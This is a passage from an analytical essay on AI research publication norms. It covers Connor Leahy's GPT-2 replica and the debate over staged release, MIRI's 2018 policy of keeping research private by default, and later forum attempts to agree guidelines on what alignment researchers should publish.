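An argument from Buck Shlegeris changed Leahy's mind. Shlegeris worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that Leahy admired. He conceded that releasing the model would do little direct harm, but he worried about how AI companies would behave with far more powerful systems. A company has good reason to rush if it expects ridicule for pausing to check for danger and expects somebody else to publish anyway. OpenAI had made an early attempt at caution, and Shlegeris wanted other researchers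 to respect it so that caution would be normal by the time those systems existed.

Six days after his first essay, Leahy reversed his position in a second, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, announcing that he would not release the model. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2, but he argued that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous and that researchers needed accepted safety norms before then. Because careers and market share depend on being first, he wrote, the community would have to make it respectable to delay a release for further checks, even when the worry turned out to be mistaken. He told Shevlane that he didn't want to become famous as the first person to break such a norm.

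### How good was his copy?

Leahy gave up less than he had first thought. OpenAI helped him test his model properly, and he published the results in an *Addendum*. The tests measure how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. On one set of Wikipedia articles, OpenAI's model scored 18.67 and his 43.79. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, OpenAI's scored 8.63 and his 109.47. He admitted to several beginner's mistakes, including letting his training data mix with his test data. He doubted that his model could write even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

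This makes the episode a weaker test of persuasion than it looks, because by the time Leahy announced his decision he had little to release. He replied that the flaws were easy to fix, and that somebody with more computing power could use his model as a short cut to a better one. He was a student, and being taken seriously by well-known people probably did make him readier to give way, but his conversation with OpenAI, a much more famous organisation, had not changed his mind.

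The precedent argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model, so Leahy could accept it without settling whether GPT-2 was dangerous, a question on which he and OpenAI still partly disagreed. But the same reasoning would support withholding something harmless, provided that somebody else had asked for caution first. If researchers applied it to every finding, the first person to raise a worry would have something close to a veto. The argument also rests on a guess that one student's restraint in 2019 would affect how companies behaved years later. Leahy himself thought there was only a small chance of that.

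### The students who released theirs

On 22 August 2019, two days after OpenAI published its 774-million-parameter model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a 1.5-billion-parameter one. It was the first model anyone could easily download that was roughly as good as the full GPT-2. Shevlane interprets the test results as showing that it was generally a little worse than OpenAI's largest model and better than its second largest.

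Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to rebuild. Gokaslan and Cohen had rebuilt it as master's students with no experience of language modelling, so many other people could too. The team also argued that release would help defenders. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had recently built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, and found that such models were also good at detecting machine-written text. Gokaslan and colleagues wanted other researchers to have a full-sized model to build on.

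They estimated that the computing time for training would cost about $50,000 at market prices, the same figure Howard had reached in February, but they paid none of it. They told Shevlane that the whole project had used about $500,000 worth of free computing time from Google, most of it wasted. They trained ten models with slightly different methods, and the first turned out to be the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could replicate the model for under $10,000.

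The Brown students, Gokaslan and Cohen, had tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions and got no reply. They did not ask OpenAI's policy team whether to release their model. The head of the Google programme that supplied their computers had asked them to publish quietly, because Leahy's project had attracted too much attention. Leahy had announced his plans publicly several weeks in advance, and Shlegeris has confirmed that he would not have spoken to Leahy otherwise. Gokaslan and Cohen gave nobody a similar chance to talk to them before the release. Even if someone had made the precedent argument to them, they might have answered that a false sense of security was the worse precedent.

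### One release was enough

Most of the groups that could have undercut OpenAI chose not to. Hugging Face, a company known for sharing its models freely, waited for OpenAI to go first. AI21, an Israeli company, also waited. It thought OpenAI was exaggerating the risk but deferred out of respect for colleagues who had considered it carefully. AI21's approach was very nearly the "comply in action, defy in thought" that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. NVIDIA, which makes the processors used in AI, trained a much larger model and kept it private, although it published the code. Cameron thought NVIDIA mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity. A team from Facebook and Harvard didn't publish its model either.

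Unlike Leahy and these others, the Brown students, the Grover team and the software company Salesforce released their models. The Grover team released its largest model in September, and Salesforce released one slightly larger than GPT-2 the same month. Salesforce had consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, but not OpenAI's policy team.

This is an example of the unilateralist's curse among organisations. Leahy's promise bound no one else, and the next group had its own reasons and had heard none of the arguments. Whoever was most willing to replicate the model therefore decided when a full-sized version came out.

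OpenAI did not know how many groups it needed to persuade. By August it had spoken to more than five that had replicated GPT-2, but it complained that it often didn't know whom to contact, and that these conversations required talking candidly about unpublished work. Solaiman and colleagues recommended better channels between AI organisations for this reason. They wrote that before the February announcement, OpenAI had not known whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar.

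Google's cloud-computing team had helped Leahy, the Brown students, the Grover team and Salesforce, so it could have delayed all of them by asking about their release plans before lending its machines. But Google had a commercial reason to help them. According to Shevlane, these projects advertised how easily people could train a large model on Google's processors, and for a while it was harder to do so on NVIDIA's.

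OpenAI's restrictions on access also gave some groups a reason to rebuild the model. OpenAI chose four outside research groups to study the larger versions before release. Their contracts required them to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication, and OpenAI could refuse permission only on safety grounds. The Grover team asked for access too, but OpenAI offered terms so narrow that the team decided to build its own model. The Brown students had also started out wanting to study GPT-2.

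*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access to such models. Researchers would have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. In 2019, a board might also have given more people access, which would have removed at least one motive for replication. It would have had no power over someone like Leahy, who built his copy partly because he enjoyed doing what a large company had put off limits.

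### The argument over OpenAI's choice

Many academic researchers were hostile from the start. Some suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) was still reporting that view in August. Shevlane explains that this suspicion is hard to answer because a laboratory that calls its own model dangerously capable is also claiming credit for that capability, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish the warning from self-promotion.

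Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), accepted that misuse was a real concern but thought secrecy was the wrong remedy. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs, because knowing about a technology protects people only from the deceptive kind. Zhang argued that society had survived Photoshop because everyone had heard of it. OpenAI should therefore, in Zhang's view, have made GPT-2's abilities as widely known as possible, and committed to a release date if it wanted a delay.

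The distinction is useful, though it fits spam poorly, because a flood of machine-written messages can do damage even if every reader knows machines wrote them. Zhang also argued that GPT-2's writing was too incoherent to misuse, pointing to a unicorn with one horn in one sentence and four in the next. A correction to the article weakened this point, because Zhang had linked to the wrong samples and the right ones were much closer in quality to those OpenAI had picked out. A reply in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, questioned the assumption that wider access to AI is always good.

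Howard made what is probably the best case for release but did not endorse it, concluding, "Frankly, I don't know." Howard argued that a government planning to disrupt a foreign election could easily find $100,000, so withholding the model would mainly keep it from small organisations and ordinary researchers, who might have built defences. But Howard also compared immediate release to publishing a software flaw before anyone can fix it, and did not want AI researchers to adopt that habit.

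OpenAI's staff also defended their handling of GPT-2 as a rehearsal. Cameron told Shevlane that if publication norms didn't start changing while the danger seemed like a joke, the field would be unprepared when it became serious, perhaps five years later. By November larger models were already public, and the remaining delay protected nobody. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, to give developers of future models a complete "test case" of staged release.

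The rehearsal partly succeeded as a delay. Shevlane estimates that a malicious person would have had to wait four to seven months to download something similar to the full GPT-2, somewhat longer than Howard's minimum. Google and Microsoft both withheld language models in early 2020, at least partly because of their risks, which suggests a lasting effect on large companies. The precedent had less influence outside them. Leahy went on to co-found EleutherAI, a research group that released language models and called attempts to limit their availability "a misguided attempt at security". He later started a company with a written secrecy policy.

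### The right worry at the wrong time

When it released the full model in November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written code to use it that way. Solaiman and colleagues watched forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. They found that those who talked about misusing the model showed little technical understanding, and they attributed this interest to press coverage of OpenAI's own announcement. This is the attention hazard Bostrom had described, although the talk soon died down.

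Monitoring of this kind reveals little about spies or well-organised criminals, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. There was also evidence that misuse was possible. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing from four ideologies and got it to produce fairly consistent propaganda for each. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's news stories out of ten. The average rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next size, but only to 6.91 for the largest, and OpenAI cited this small last increase as a reason to release the largest version.

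Clark, who had tried to persuade Leahy, reconsidered the episode in 2024 after moving to Anthropic, another AI company. Willison (2024) quotes the main passage in *GPT-2 five years later*. Clark still thought that well-founded forecasts of AI risk tend to come true eventually, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting the timing, extent and severity of the harm. He saw this as a serious problem for anyone using an imagined future risk to justify restrictions now, and he warned that governments rarely give up powers once they have them. Deciding whether to keep research secret requires the same kind of forecast. A researcher who correctly foresees a danger but expects it five years too early will withhold work when releasing it would have been harmless and useful.

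In 2019 fairly few groups could afford to replicate GPT-2, yet at least three released large models before OpenAI did. Training has since become very cheap. In 2024 Willison put the cost of a GPT-2-class model at around $20, though that probably refers to one of the smaller sizes. In January 2026 the open-source project nanochat produced a model that matched the full GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. Training took about three hours on one rented machine and cost $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for OpenAI's original run. By March 2026 nanochat's contributors had cut the time to two hours.

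## MIRI's decision in 2018 to keep research private by default

In November 2018, MIRI, an institute that works on the theory of AI alignment, announced that it would stop publishing most of its research. Its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), explained in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most results would now be "nondisclosed-by-default". They would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. This policy was already in place in June 2019, when Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI employee, persuaded Connor Leahy to keep his copy of GPT-2 private.

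Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that MIRI was the first AI research group to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark of OpenAI told Axios that the decision was useful, if only because it would produce data about the consequences. Other researchers have since learned a fair amount about the drawbacks of such a rule, but much less about its benefits, because nobody outside MIRI can check whether the withheld results were dangerous.

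### A search for new foundations

MIRI calls its main aim "deconfusion", which Soares defines roughly as becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. For example, at ten he was puzzled that infinity plus eight is still infinity, but by twenty he had learned the better concepts mathematicians had worked out, and it no longer puzzled him. Soares thought people were similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal, and that they needed to clear this up before anyone built one.

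Most current AI systems learn by gradient descent, which improves a neural network through a huge number of small adjustments. People can build very capable systems this way without understanding how they work. In 2017 MIRI began looking for a completely different basis for AI, one that would be transparent and controllable from the start. Its researchers wrote experimental software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. Soares admitted that the work was speculative and that nobody would soon be using it for tasks such as sorting images. Any danger from publishing it was therefore probably years away.

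### The case for a private default

Soares explained the danger with two examples from mathematics. The first is interval arithmetic. An ordinary program calculates a square root from a single number, which has a small rounding error. Interval arithmetic uses a lower and an upper limit instead, so for a number between 4 and 9 it gives a root between 2 and 3. The user then knows how large the error can be, but the calculation is no faster. If MIRI's insights were like this, they would make AI safer without making it more powerful, and MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

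The second example is probability theory. It was central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms, though nobody can identify a cat in a photograph with probability theory alone and a programmer can build an image classifier while hardly thinking about it. An insight of this type could help people build stronger systems many years later, in a way its discoverer would never have guessed. Soares thought it was very hard to predict what an insight would lead to, and concluded that MIRI should delay releases, potentially for a very long time.

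He acknowledged that the danger would be smaller if ordinary deep learning were already close to human-level AI, because MIRI's ideas would then come too late to influence how people built it. His colleagues disagreed about how close it was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if human-level AI was near.

This is a good argument for caution about basic research, but it applies to benefits as well as harms. If nobody can predict what an insight will lead to, nobody can predict how much it would help a safety researcher elsewhere. MIRI would usually release a result only for a specific benefit it could already foresee, so in effect it gave far more weight to unforeseeable harms than to unforeseeable benefits. Soares answered that few outsiders used MIRI's ideas anyway. He compared its current research to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could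 safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

A more unusual reason was to help researchers think freely. Several of them, including Soares, had noticed that they avoided ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't yet examined. Examining an idea takes time, and the ones they avoided might have included those they most needed. MIRI had tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would leave without a tedious procedure and everybody's active support, and people reported thinking more freely there. Under a private default, a researcher anywhere in the organisation can discuss an idea with colleagues and consider its dangers only when somebody wants to publish it.

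In the comments on Rob Bensinger's forum post *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), David Manheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where specialists avoid publicly discussing how to prevent an attack in case they prompt someone to attempt one. He agreed that having to keep what one thinks separate from what one says is a real drawback.

Soares's evidence was researchers' accounts of their own experience, and not all researchers agreed. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher until 2024, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secretive research lacks the feedback loops of public research. Demski's impression was that this lack slows research significantly, "contrary to some views at MIRI". Soares and Demski may both be right about different stages of the work, since privacy could help people produce ideas while outside criticism helps them abandon the bad ones.

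Delaying publication also left MIRI free to publish a result later, share it only with other closed safety groups, or develop it further. Soares expected to be better at making such choices in the future. He conceded that releasing a result late gives other people less time to build on it and makes it more likely that someone will already have spent effort rediscovering it.

Much of his case was unrelated to hazards. He was in a hurry, thought explaining early ideas took too much time, and wanted researchers to stop worrying about how their work would look to outsiders. These are sensible reasons for keeping research private, but they mean that an outsider who learns MIRI has withheld a result can't infer that anyone there considers it dangerous. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, wrote in 2025 that people might slightly overestimate how much MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. Sabien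 confirmed that this fear was the reason for the closed research, but said it was not why MIRI didn't publish full lists of its outputs and spending.

### The costs Soares expected

Soares listed five costs and expected them to be substantial:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers, and harder to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to try working with people.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without its insights.
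- Its own staff would get less feedback from visitors and outside colleagues.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and have social costs.

MIRI planned to work hard on recruitment, and Soares wasn't very worried that the policy would slow down other researchers. He expected MIRI to bear the policy's other drawbacks in full, and these were why it hadn't adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018, money was less scarce and MIRI was less interested in winning people over to its cause.

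Readers of Bensinger's post mostly worried about how the policy would affect people outside MIRI. Ben Pace thought it quite sensible for a group that wanted to concentrate, but "a very bad strategy" for building up a field. Donald Hobson pointed out that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were probably still students, who read MIRI's work to find out whether they could do such research themselves. A doctoral student who studied how to limit an AI system's side effects expected to be frustrated at duplicating insights MIRI already had, but still thought the policy might be beneficial.

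Recruitment was close to target at first. By December 2019 MIRI had added eight research staff in two years, with a ninth about to start, against a target of about ten. These numbers are little evidence of the policy's effect, because it had been public for only half of that time.

Soares mentioned a result that other researchers might have wanted. While working on the new programme, he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which concerns when an AI system that can rewrite itself will preserve desirable properties, such as those that make it safe. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and explained that he no longer spent much time writing papers. A year later he still hadn't published it. If his explanation is complete, a useful result stayed private because nobody had written it up, not because anyone had judged it dangerous.

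### Who decided in practice

MIRI's researchers seem to have kept much of the power to decide what stayed private. Soares's announcement described no committee or outside reviewer, and no formal levels of secrecy like those that Conjecture, Leahy's later company, wrote down in 2022. In a comment on Evan Hubinger's *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (2019), a colleague wrote that if all the researchers on a project thought it should obviously be public, it should be, without "a bunch of bureaucracy".

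The colleague saw the policy as a way to help researchers who felt uneasy about publishing. Machine learning rewards publication so strongly that many people will decide too quickly that their work is safe. If research is private by default, they don't have to decide until they are ready. The colleague did not think MIRI should overrule a conclusion that researchers had considered carefully.

MIRI exempted Hubinger's research agenda from the private default because Hubinger had joined after an internship at OpenAI and wanted to keep collaborating with researchers at other organisations. Hubinger would continue to check results for possible harm and try to publish everything that didn't seem to pose a meaningful risk. Another researcher, whom MIRI funded, said the policy had no direct effect. Both before and after 2018, this researcher decided alone what to publish and didn't pursue ideas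 that seemed likely to increase risk.

The policy therefore changed the default and gave researchers more time, but it didn't require them to consult anyone with a different view. The colleague's version is close to a unanimity rule, since one uneasy researcher can keep a project private for now. In the formal model of the unilateralist's curse, each person has a 15.9% chance of wrongly judging a mildly useful finding to be harmful. With three people on a project, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 40%, while the chance that all three wrongly approve a mildly harmful finding is only 0.4%.

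Those figures assume that the three judge independently. MIRI's researchers had similar beliefs about why AI was dangerous and what kind of research might help, so they probably shared some errors that an outside reviewer could have caught. Few people outside MIRI were doing similar work, so if MIRI wrongly withheld something, another group was less likely than usual to publish the same thing.

### Secrecy between colleagues

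Jessica Taylor (2021), a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described stricter secrecy inside the organisation in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected non-profit. Taylor left before MIRI announced the 2018 policy, so her account covers earlier practices.

According to Taylor, MIRI became very secretive about research around 2017, as its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. She and other researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because somebody with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. Taylor also says people discouraged her from writing a blog post about when AI would arrive, arguing that a serious public discussion would make it come sooner.

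If her account is accurate, researchers in 2017 worked under nearly the opposite of the conditions Soares described a year later, when he said a private default would let them share ideas inside MIRI before vetting them. MIRI may have relaxed its internal rules between those years, or different teams may have had different experiences.

Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that she had misunderstood him in some of the conversations she described. His main example was about a possible plan for using advanced AI. He did not say whether the rule against asking had existed.

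Other people in the discussion defended such a rule. One pointed out that people with government security clearances routinely work under similar restrictions, and sometimes can't admit that a project exists. Another suggested that many MIRI researchers had preferred to say nothing because it was easier than keeping track of what they were allowed to say. Taylor answered that the rule was compulsory. She also argued that it hid only who had a secret project, and that knowing this would tell an outsider almost nothing about AI. Researchers could have said they were working on something secret without describing it.

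That is a strong objection to this particular rule, since her alternative protects the research nearly as well and lets colleagues talk about everything else. It is a much weaker objection to keeping results inside the organisation.

Taylor also linked the atmosphere around MIRI to a mental-health crisis she had in October 2017. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, blamed other influences, and Taylor responded in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). Outsiders cannot determine the cause, and it has little bearing on whether the rule against asking existed.

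### Paying for research nobody could see

Donors had to decide whether to support work they couldn't read. In late 2019 a reviewer who compared AI safety charities found it hard to donate to MIRI in good faith. Researchers who publish nothing may be protecting the world from a dangerous idea, but they may also have produced nothing worth publishing, enjoy believing they have exciting secrets, or be hiding something bad. The reviewer thought MIRI's staff seemed intelligent, but noted that talented groups have spent years on pointless work in isolation.

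A supporter of MIRI replied that outsiders had hardly checked the research even when it was public. Most academics ignored it, and the few people who engaged with it tended to say they didn't see why it would work. The supporter had always relied on MIRI's general reasoning about AI and on its yearly reports, and was reassured that MIRI admitted in the latest one to slower progress than it had hoped. A MIRI-funded researcher suggested that donors judge an organisation by its public output alone and treat the private part somewhat like management overhead.

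The supporter was probably right that few people had read MIRI's papers closely, but its largest donor, Open Philanthropy, was one of them. The foundation, which has funded much of the field's work, reviewed some of MIRI's research before the policy and judged that a bright, unsupervised graduate student might have produced as much in one to three years. It later gave MIRI far more money, and participants in the 2019 discussion recalled that a paper on logical induction had helped change its mind. Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI had spent almost six months considering whether the result was too dangerous to release. If MIRI had withheld the paper, it might have lost its best evidence that it deserved the money.

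The funding that Soares had worried about kept coming after 2018. Open Philanthropy made a new grant in February 2019 and recommended another, of $7,703,750, in 2020. Both times it said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. MIRI (2020) calculated that Open Philanthropy would pay for about 60% of its budget in 2020 and 2021. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million in total, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

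Combining several people's judgements reduces individual errors, but it can't supply information that none of them has. Unless MIRI showed the committee unpublished work in confidence, the committee was judging the researchers and their earlier results. MIRI could keep its research private and still raise money largely because it had built up trust while it still published. A new group with the same rule and no public record would have much more trouble raising money.

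### What became of the research

In December 2020, two years after the announcement, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* reported that the programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope for the programme to make it their main work. They also thought progress was too slow, given how soon human-level AI might arrive. Soares didn't know whether the researchers had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others began looking for something new.

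Outside readers might have helped with that diagnosis, since a mathematician at another institution can sometimes find a flaw that a theory's inventors missed, though perhaps nobody would have taken the trouble. But anyone who now tries something similar can learn very little from the failure, beyond the fact that MIRI looked for an alternative to gradient descent and lost confidence in its approach.

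MIRI continued to publish some other work, including, in 2020, Scott Garrabrant's new mathematical description of agents and Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one has considered. However, MIRI warned that its public research was not representative of its research as a whole.

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, and began to press for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. The following year it closed the research team Demski belonged to. Demski still thought that some work should be secret, mainly dangerous work on capabilities, but felt burned out by doing secret work. People at MIRI had always had the idea that if they came up with something good enough, "something would happen", though it was never clear to Demski what. Soares had written in 2018 that MIRI's findings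 would eventually have to reach the people who build AI, but Demski's recollection suggests that at least some of the researchers never knew how this was supposed to happen.

MIRI didn't announce a release of the withheld results in its 2020 update or in the strategy update that followed its change of direction in 2023. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it is withholding something dangerous or only some unsuccessful mathematics. The results could be dangerous even though the programme failed, because an idea that doesn't lead to safe AI can still help someone build a more powerful system.

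Soares's argument suggests that the danger of publishing has probably shrunk. He wrote in 2018 that MIRI's insights would matter less to capabilities if ordinary deep learning was already close to human-level AI. By 2023, some people at MIRI thought that existing methods might be enough to produce dangerously powerful systems with few or no new ideas. If they were right, an unfinished alternative to those methods is unlikely to speed up AI development much, and there is less reason to withhold it than there was. But Soares's announcement set no date for reviewing the withheld results.

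## Attempts to agree guidelines on the alignment forums, 2020 to 2026

MIRI's policy bound only its own staff, and most people writing about AI alignment in 2020 had no similar policy to follow. That September, Vanessa Kosoy asked for common guidelines in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss their work. She thought it unreasonable to expect every researcher to solve the problem alone. Deciding what to publish takes technical knowledge and an understanding of how research progresses, which a researcher would have to get elsewhere, for example from history.

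Organisations concerned with AI risk might already have policies, but as far as Kosoy knew, they did not share or discuss them. She worried that choices that look reasonable individually could add up to a bad outcome. For example, if two groups each expect the other to keep its best safety ideas private, each has a reason to do the same.

Kosoy wanted the discussion to settle how to tell whether a result is fit to publish, whom to ask for advice, and what to do with a result that isn't, but she didn't propose a policy herself. The last question includes which small circle could see the result and whether the researcher could run experiments on it in secret. Kosoy expected the answers to change over time. She thought most results have to be public, so that others can use them, as long as no single group is likely to build safe human-level AI unaided. A group close to building it has more reason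 for secrecy. She added that a result that brings powerful AI closer can still be worth publishing if it improves the chances of a good outcome.

### Rules, advice and whom to include

In a long reply, a commenter who had also been working on Kosoy's mathematical theory doubted that anyone could write good rules in advance. The commenter argued that rules sort results into categories, but nobody expects a really new result, so someone who looks at the details will do better. The commenter did want one fixed step, that researchers who are unsure should talk to a few senior people before publishing, so the least careful person would no longer decide. The commenter acknowledged that the unilateralist's curse would remain between organisations, because the least careful organisation would still decide.

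The commenter also thought that AI organisations, unlike weapons designers, could post a slightly worrying result under a pseudonym and never mention it again. So many AI papers come out that a public one can have five citations and hardly any readers. Openly trying to suppress something can backfire. In 1979 the American government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, and people took this as a sign that the article was at least partly right. Some of the supposed secrets had already appeared in a students' encyclopedia. Another participant replied that pseudonyms could backfire too, because software that compares writing styles might one day reveal who wrote under them.

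A researcher who had been "just winging it" with their own posts wanted guidance and resources instead of a policy. Moderators can enforce a policy on their own site, but an author who disagrees with it will publish elsewhere. The discussion also produced a proposal for a web page that would list trusted people to consult in confidence and link to existing guidelines without officially endorsing any. This was probably the most practical proposal, because it needed some volunteers but didn't require agreement about which results are dangerous. But two years later porby (2022), in *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, knew of no infrastructure for sharing sensitive work, and neither did the people porby had asked. Researchers shared Google documents with friends, which was hard to do safely on a larger scale.

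In a third group of comments, readers urged Kosoy to include the wider AI community, since the guidelines would affect its members and people tend to get defensive when outsiders push for rules. She refused because she wanted guidelines for her own research and for others who shared her view of the risk, which most AI researchers didn't. She believed that most of their work was harmful, and she wanted to withhold information from them much more than from the general public.

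Her position is consistent, because a group can hardly ask people whether to hide something from them. But it means everyone who wrote or applied the guidelines would start from similar beliefs about AI, so they would probably share some mistakes. It also limits what the guidelines could achieve, since a machine-learning researcher who found the same result independently would have no reason to follow them.

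### Comparing safety with capabilities

One commenter suggested publishing a result if it adds more safety per unit of capabilities than the rest of the world's research does. A researcher could apply this test without asking anybody. The commenter treated safety and capabilities as two quantities that research adds to, and assumed that powerful AI arrives when capabilities reach a certain level and turns out well if there is enough safety research by then.

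To see why, suppose that powerful AI arrives when capabilities reach K, and that the world's research produces R units of safety for every unit of capabilities. Safety will have reached RK by the time the AI arrives. Now somebody publishes a paper that adds a units of safety and c units of capabilities. The rest of the world has only K − c units of capabilities left to produce, so the final amount of safety is

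$$R(K-c)+a = RK + (a-Rc)$$

The paper helps if its ratio of safety to capabilities (a/c) is greater than the world's (R). For example, if powerful AI needs 1,000 units of capabilities and the world produces one unit of safety for every 20 of capabilities, safety will reach 50 units by then. A paper with one unit of safety and ten of capabilities raises that to 50.5, while one with the same amount of safety but 30 units of capabilities lowers it to 49.5, because powerful AI arrives sooner and the safety the paper adds doesn't make up for the lost time.

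Nearly every safety paper would pass this test, because so much AI research, including the design of faster chips, adds no safety. Passing may not mean much either, since if safe AI needs 100 units of safety and the world is heading for 50, another half a unit won't make AI safe. A later discussion raised a stricter version, which compares a paper's share of the remaining safety work with its share of the remaining capabilities work. The paper with one unit of safety and ten of capabilities does 1% of each, so it only breaks even. If all research did better than that, the safety work would be finished before the capabilities work.

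Kosoy found two cases in which the original test gives the wrong answer. In one, a researcher produces a result every year. Most are far better than the world's average, but one is only slightly better. Suppose her usual result adds five units of safety and almost no capabilities, while the weak one adds one unit of safety and 19 of capabilities. If the world produces 100 units of capabilities a year, publishing the weak result brings powerful AI about ten weeks closer. The weak result gains 0.05 units of safety by the formula above, but she loses ten weeks of her better work, worth about 0.95 units. She should keep the weak result private although it passes the test.

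In Kosoy's other case, progress is unpredictable and the world is on course for failure. The best hope may then be an unexpected development, which would take time to arrive. Even a paper that matches the world's average does harm in this case, because it leaves less time for one. For someone who is pessimistic enough, the argument supports delaying almost all AI research.

*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* describes a model from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that gives a much less cautious answer for the field as a whole. The model uses three numbers. A is the share of AI researchers who work on existential safety, for which Christiano thought 1% or 10% was a very conservative guess. B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore the side effects of their work, as a fraction of how much they would by working on capabilities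 directly. He guessed 10%. C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month, relative to the benefit of speeding up safety by a month.

A month of work by all the safety researchers then moves safety forward by a month and capabilities by A × B months, so the harm outweighs the benefit only if A × B × C is greater than 1. With A and B both at 10%, a month of faster capabilities would have to be more than 100 times as bad as a month of faster safety research is good, and with A at 1%, more than 1,000 times as bad. This is a good reason not to shut down safety research over its average side effects, but it is a much weaker guide to any single paper, because B could be close to zero for most papers and enormous for a few.

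### Rating how dangerous a result is

Kosoy accepted that no guideline could replace a close look at the result, but she thought a guideline could direct attention to the right things. She suggested keeping a list of the ingredients AI still needs to transform the world, and judging each result in three ways.

| What to judge | Steps, from least to most dangerous |
|---|---|
| Progress towards a missing ingredient | Relevant but clearly not enough; may or may not be enough; plausibly a full solution |
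| Concreteness | An abstract idea; an impractical method; a practical method |
| Surprise | Combines ideas from the field; improves an idea from the field; applies an idea outside its field; comes completely out of the blue |

The doctoral student's cheaper way of training models is a practical method, so it gets the top rating for concreteness. It probably rates low on progress, because it makes existing models cheaper to train without adding anything they lack. Kosoy did not say how to combine the three ratings, so the student would know what to consider but would still have to decide for herself.

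Kosoy recognised that an accurate list of the missing ingredients would be useful to anyone trying to build powerful AI, which is a reason to keep the guidelines themselves secret. But secret guidelines would be hard to debate or learn to apply. A new result might also show that the list was wrong.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, described an extreme version of the same approach in 2022. He wrote that ideally he would work out the whole route to human-level AI, without telling anyone or even writing it down, and then avoid publishing anything along that route. He admitted that the first step would be hard. Even if he managed it, nobody else could use or correct what he had worked out.

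### Pledges without penalties

Kosoy intended her guidelines to be entirely voluntary, since she had no way to enforce them. At most she imagined "soft enforcement", in which researchers who pledged to follow the guidelines would earn somewhat more trust, and those trusted enough would hear about unpublished work and take part in decisions. She conceded that the rules would always leave room for interpretation and personal judgement.

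The reward could work well on people who want to join, if the members have something worth seeing. It has little effect on people who don't want to join, and publication has its own rewards. *niplav's shortform* lists the lack of incentives to withhold dangerous information as part of the problem, and outlines a system for reducing the spread of such information. niplav and a co-author thought the system would probably do more harm than good in biosecurity. They expected it to do more good than harm in AI capabilities research, because sharing habits there were already so poor.

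Even a few people outside an agreement can defeat it. Suppose 25 people know a mildly harmful finding, and 20 of them pledge to keep it private and keep their word. In the formal model, the chance that at least one of the other five releases it is 57.8%, compared with 98.7% if nobody pledges. With 24 pledges, the chance is still 15.9%. The figures with pledges are probably too low, because the people who refuse to pledge are likely to be those who see the least danger.

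### Relying on obscurity

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who studies abstraction, published his own principles in July 2022, two days before Conjecture released a secrecy policy on which he and Kosoy had both commented. He began by observing that almost nobody reads theoretical research. By his estimate, the median paper gets roughly no citations from other people, and most people who cite a paper haven't read all of it. He argued that turning a theoretical idea into something that works takes at least months and that most ideas fail along the way, so people who build AI systems sensibly ignore an idea until they see an impressive demonstration.

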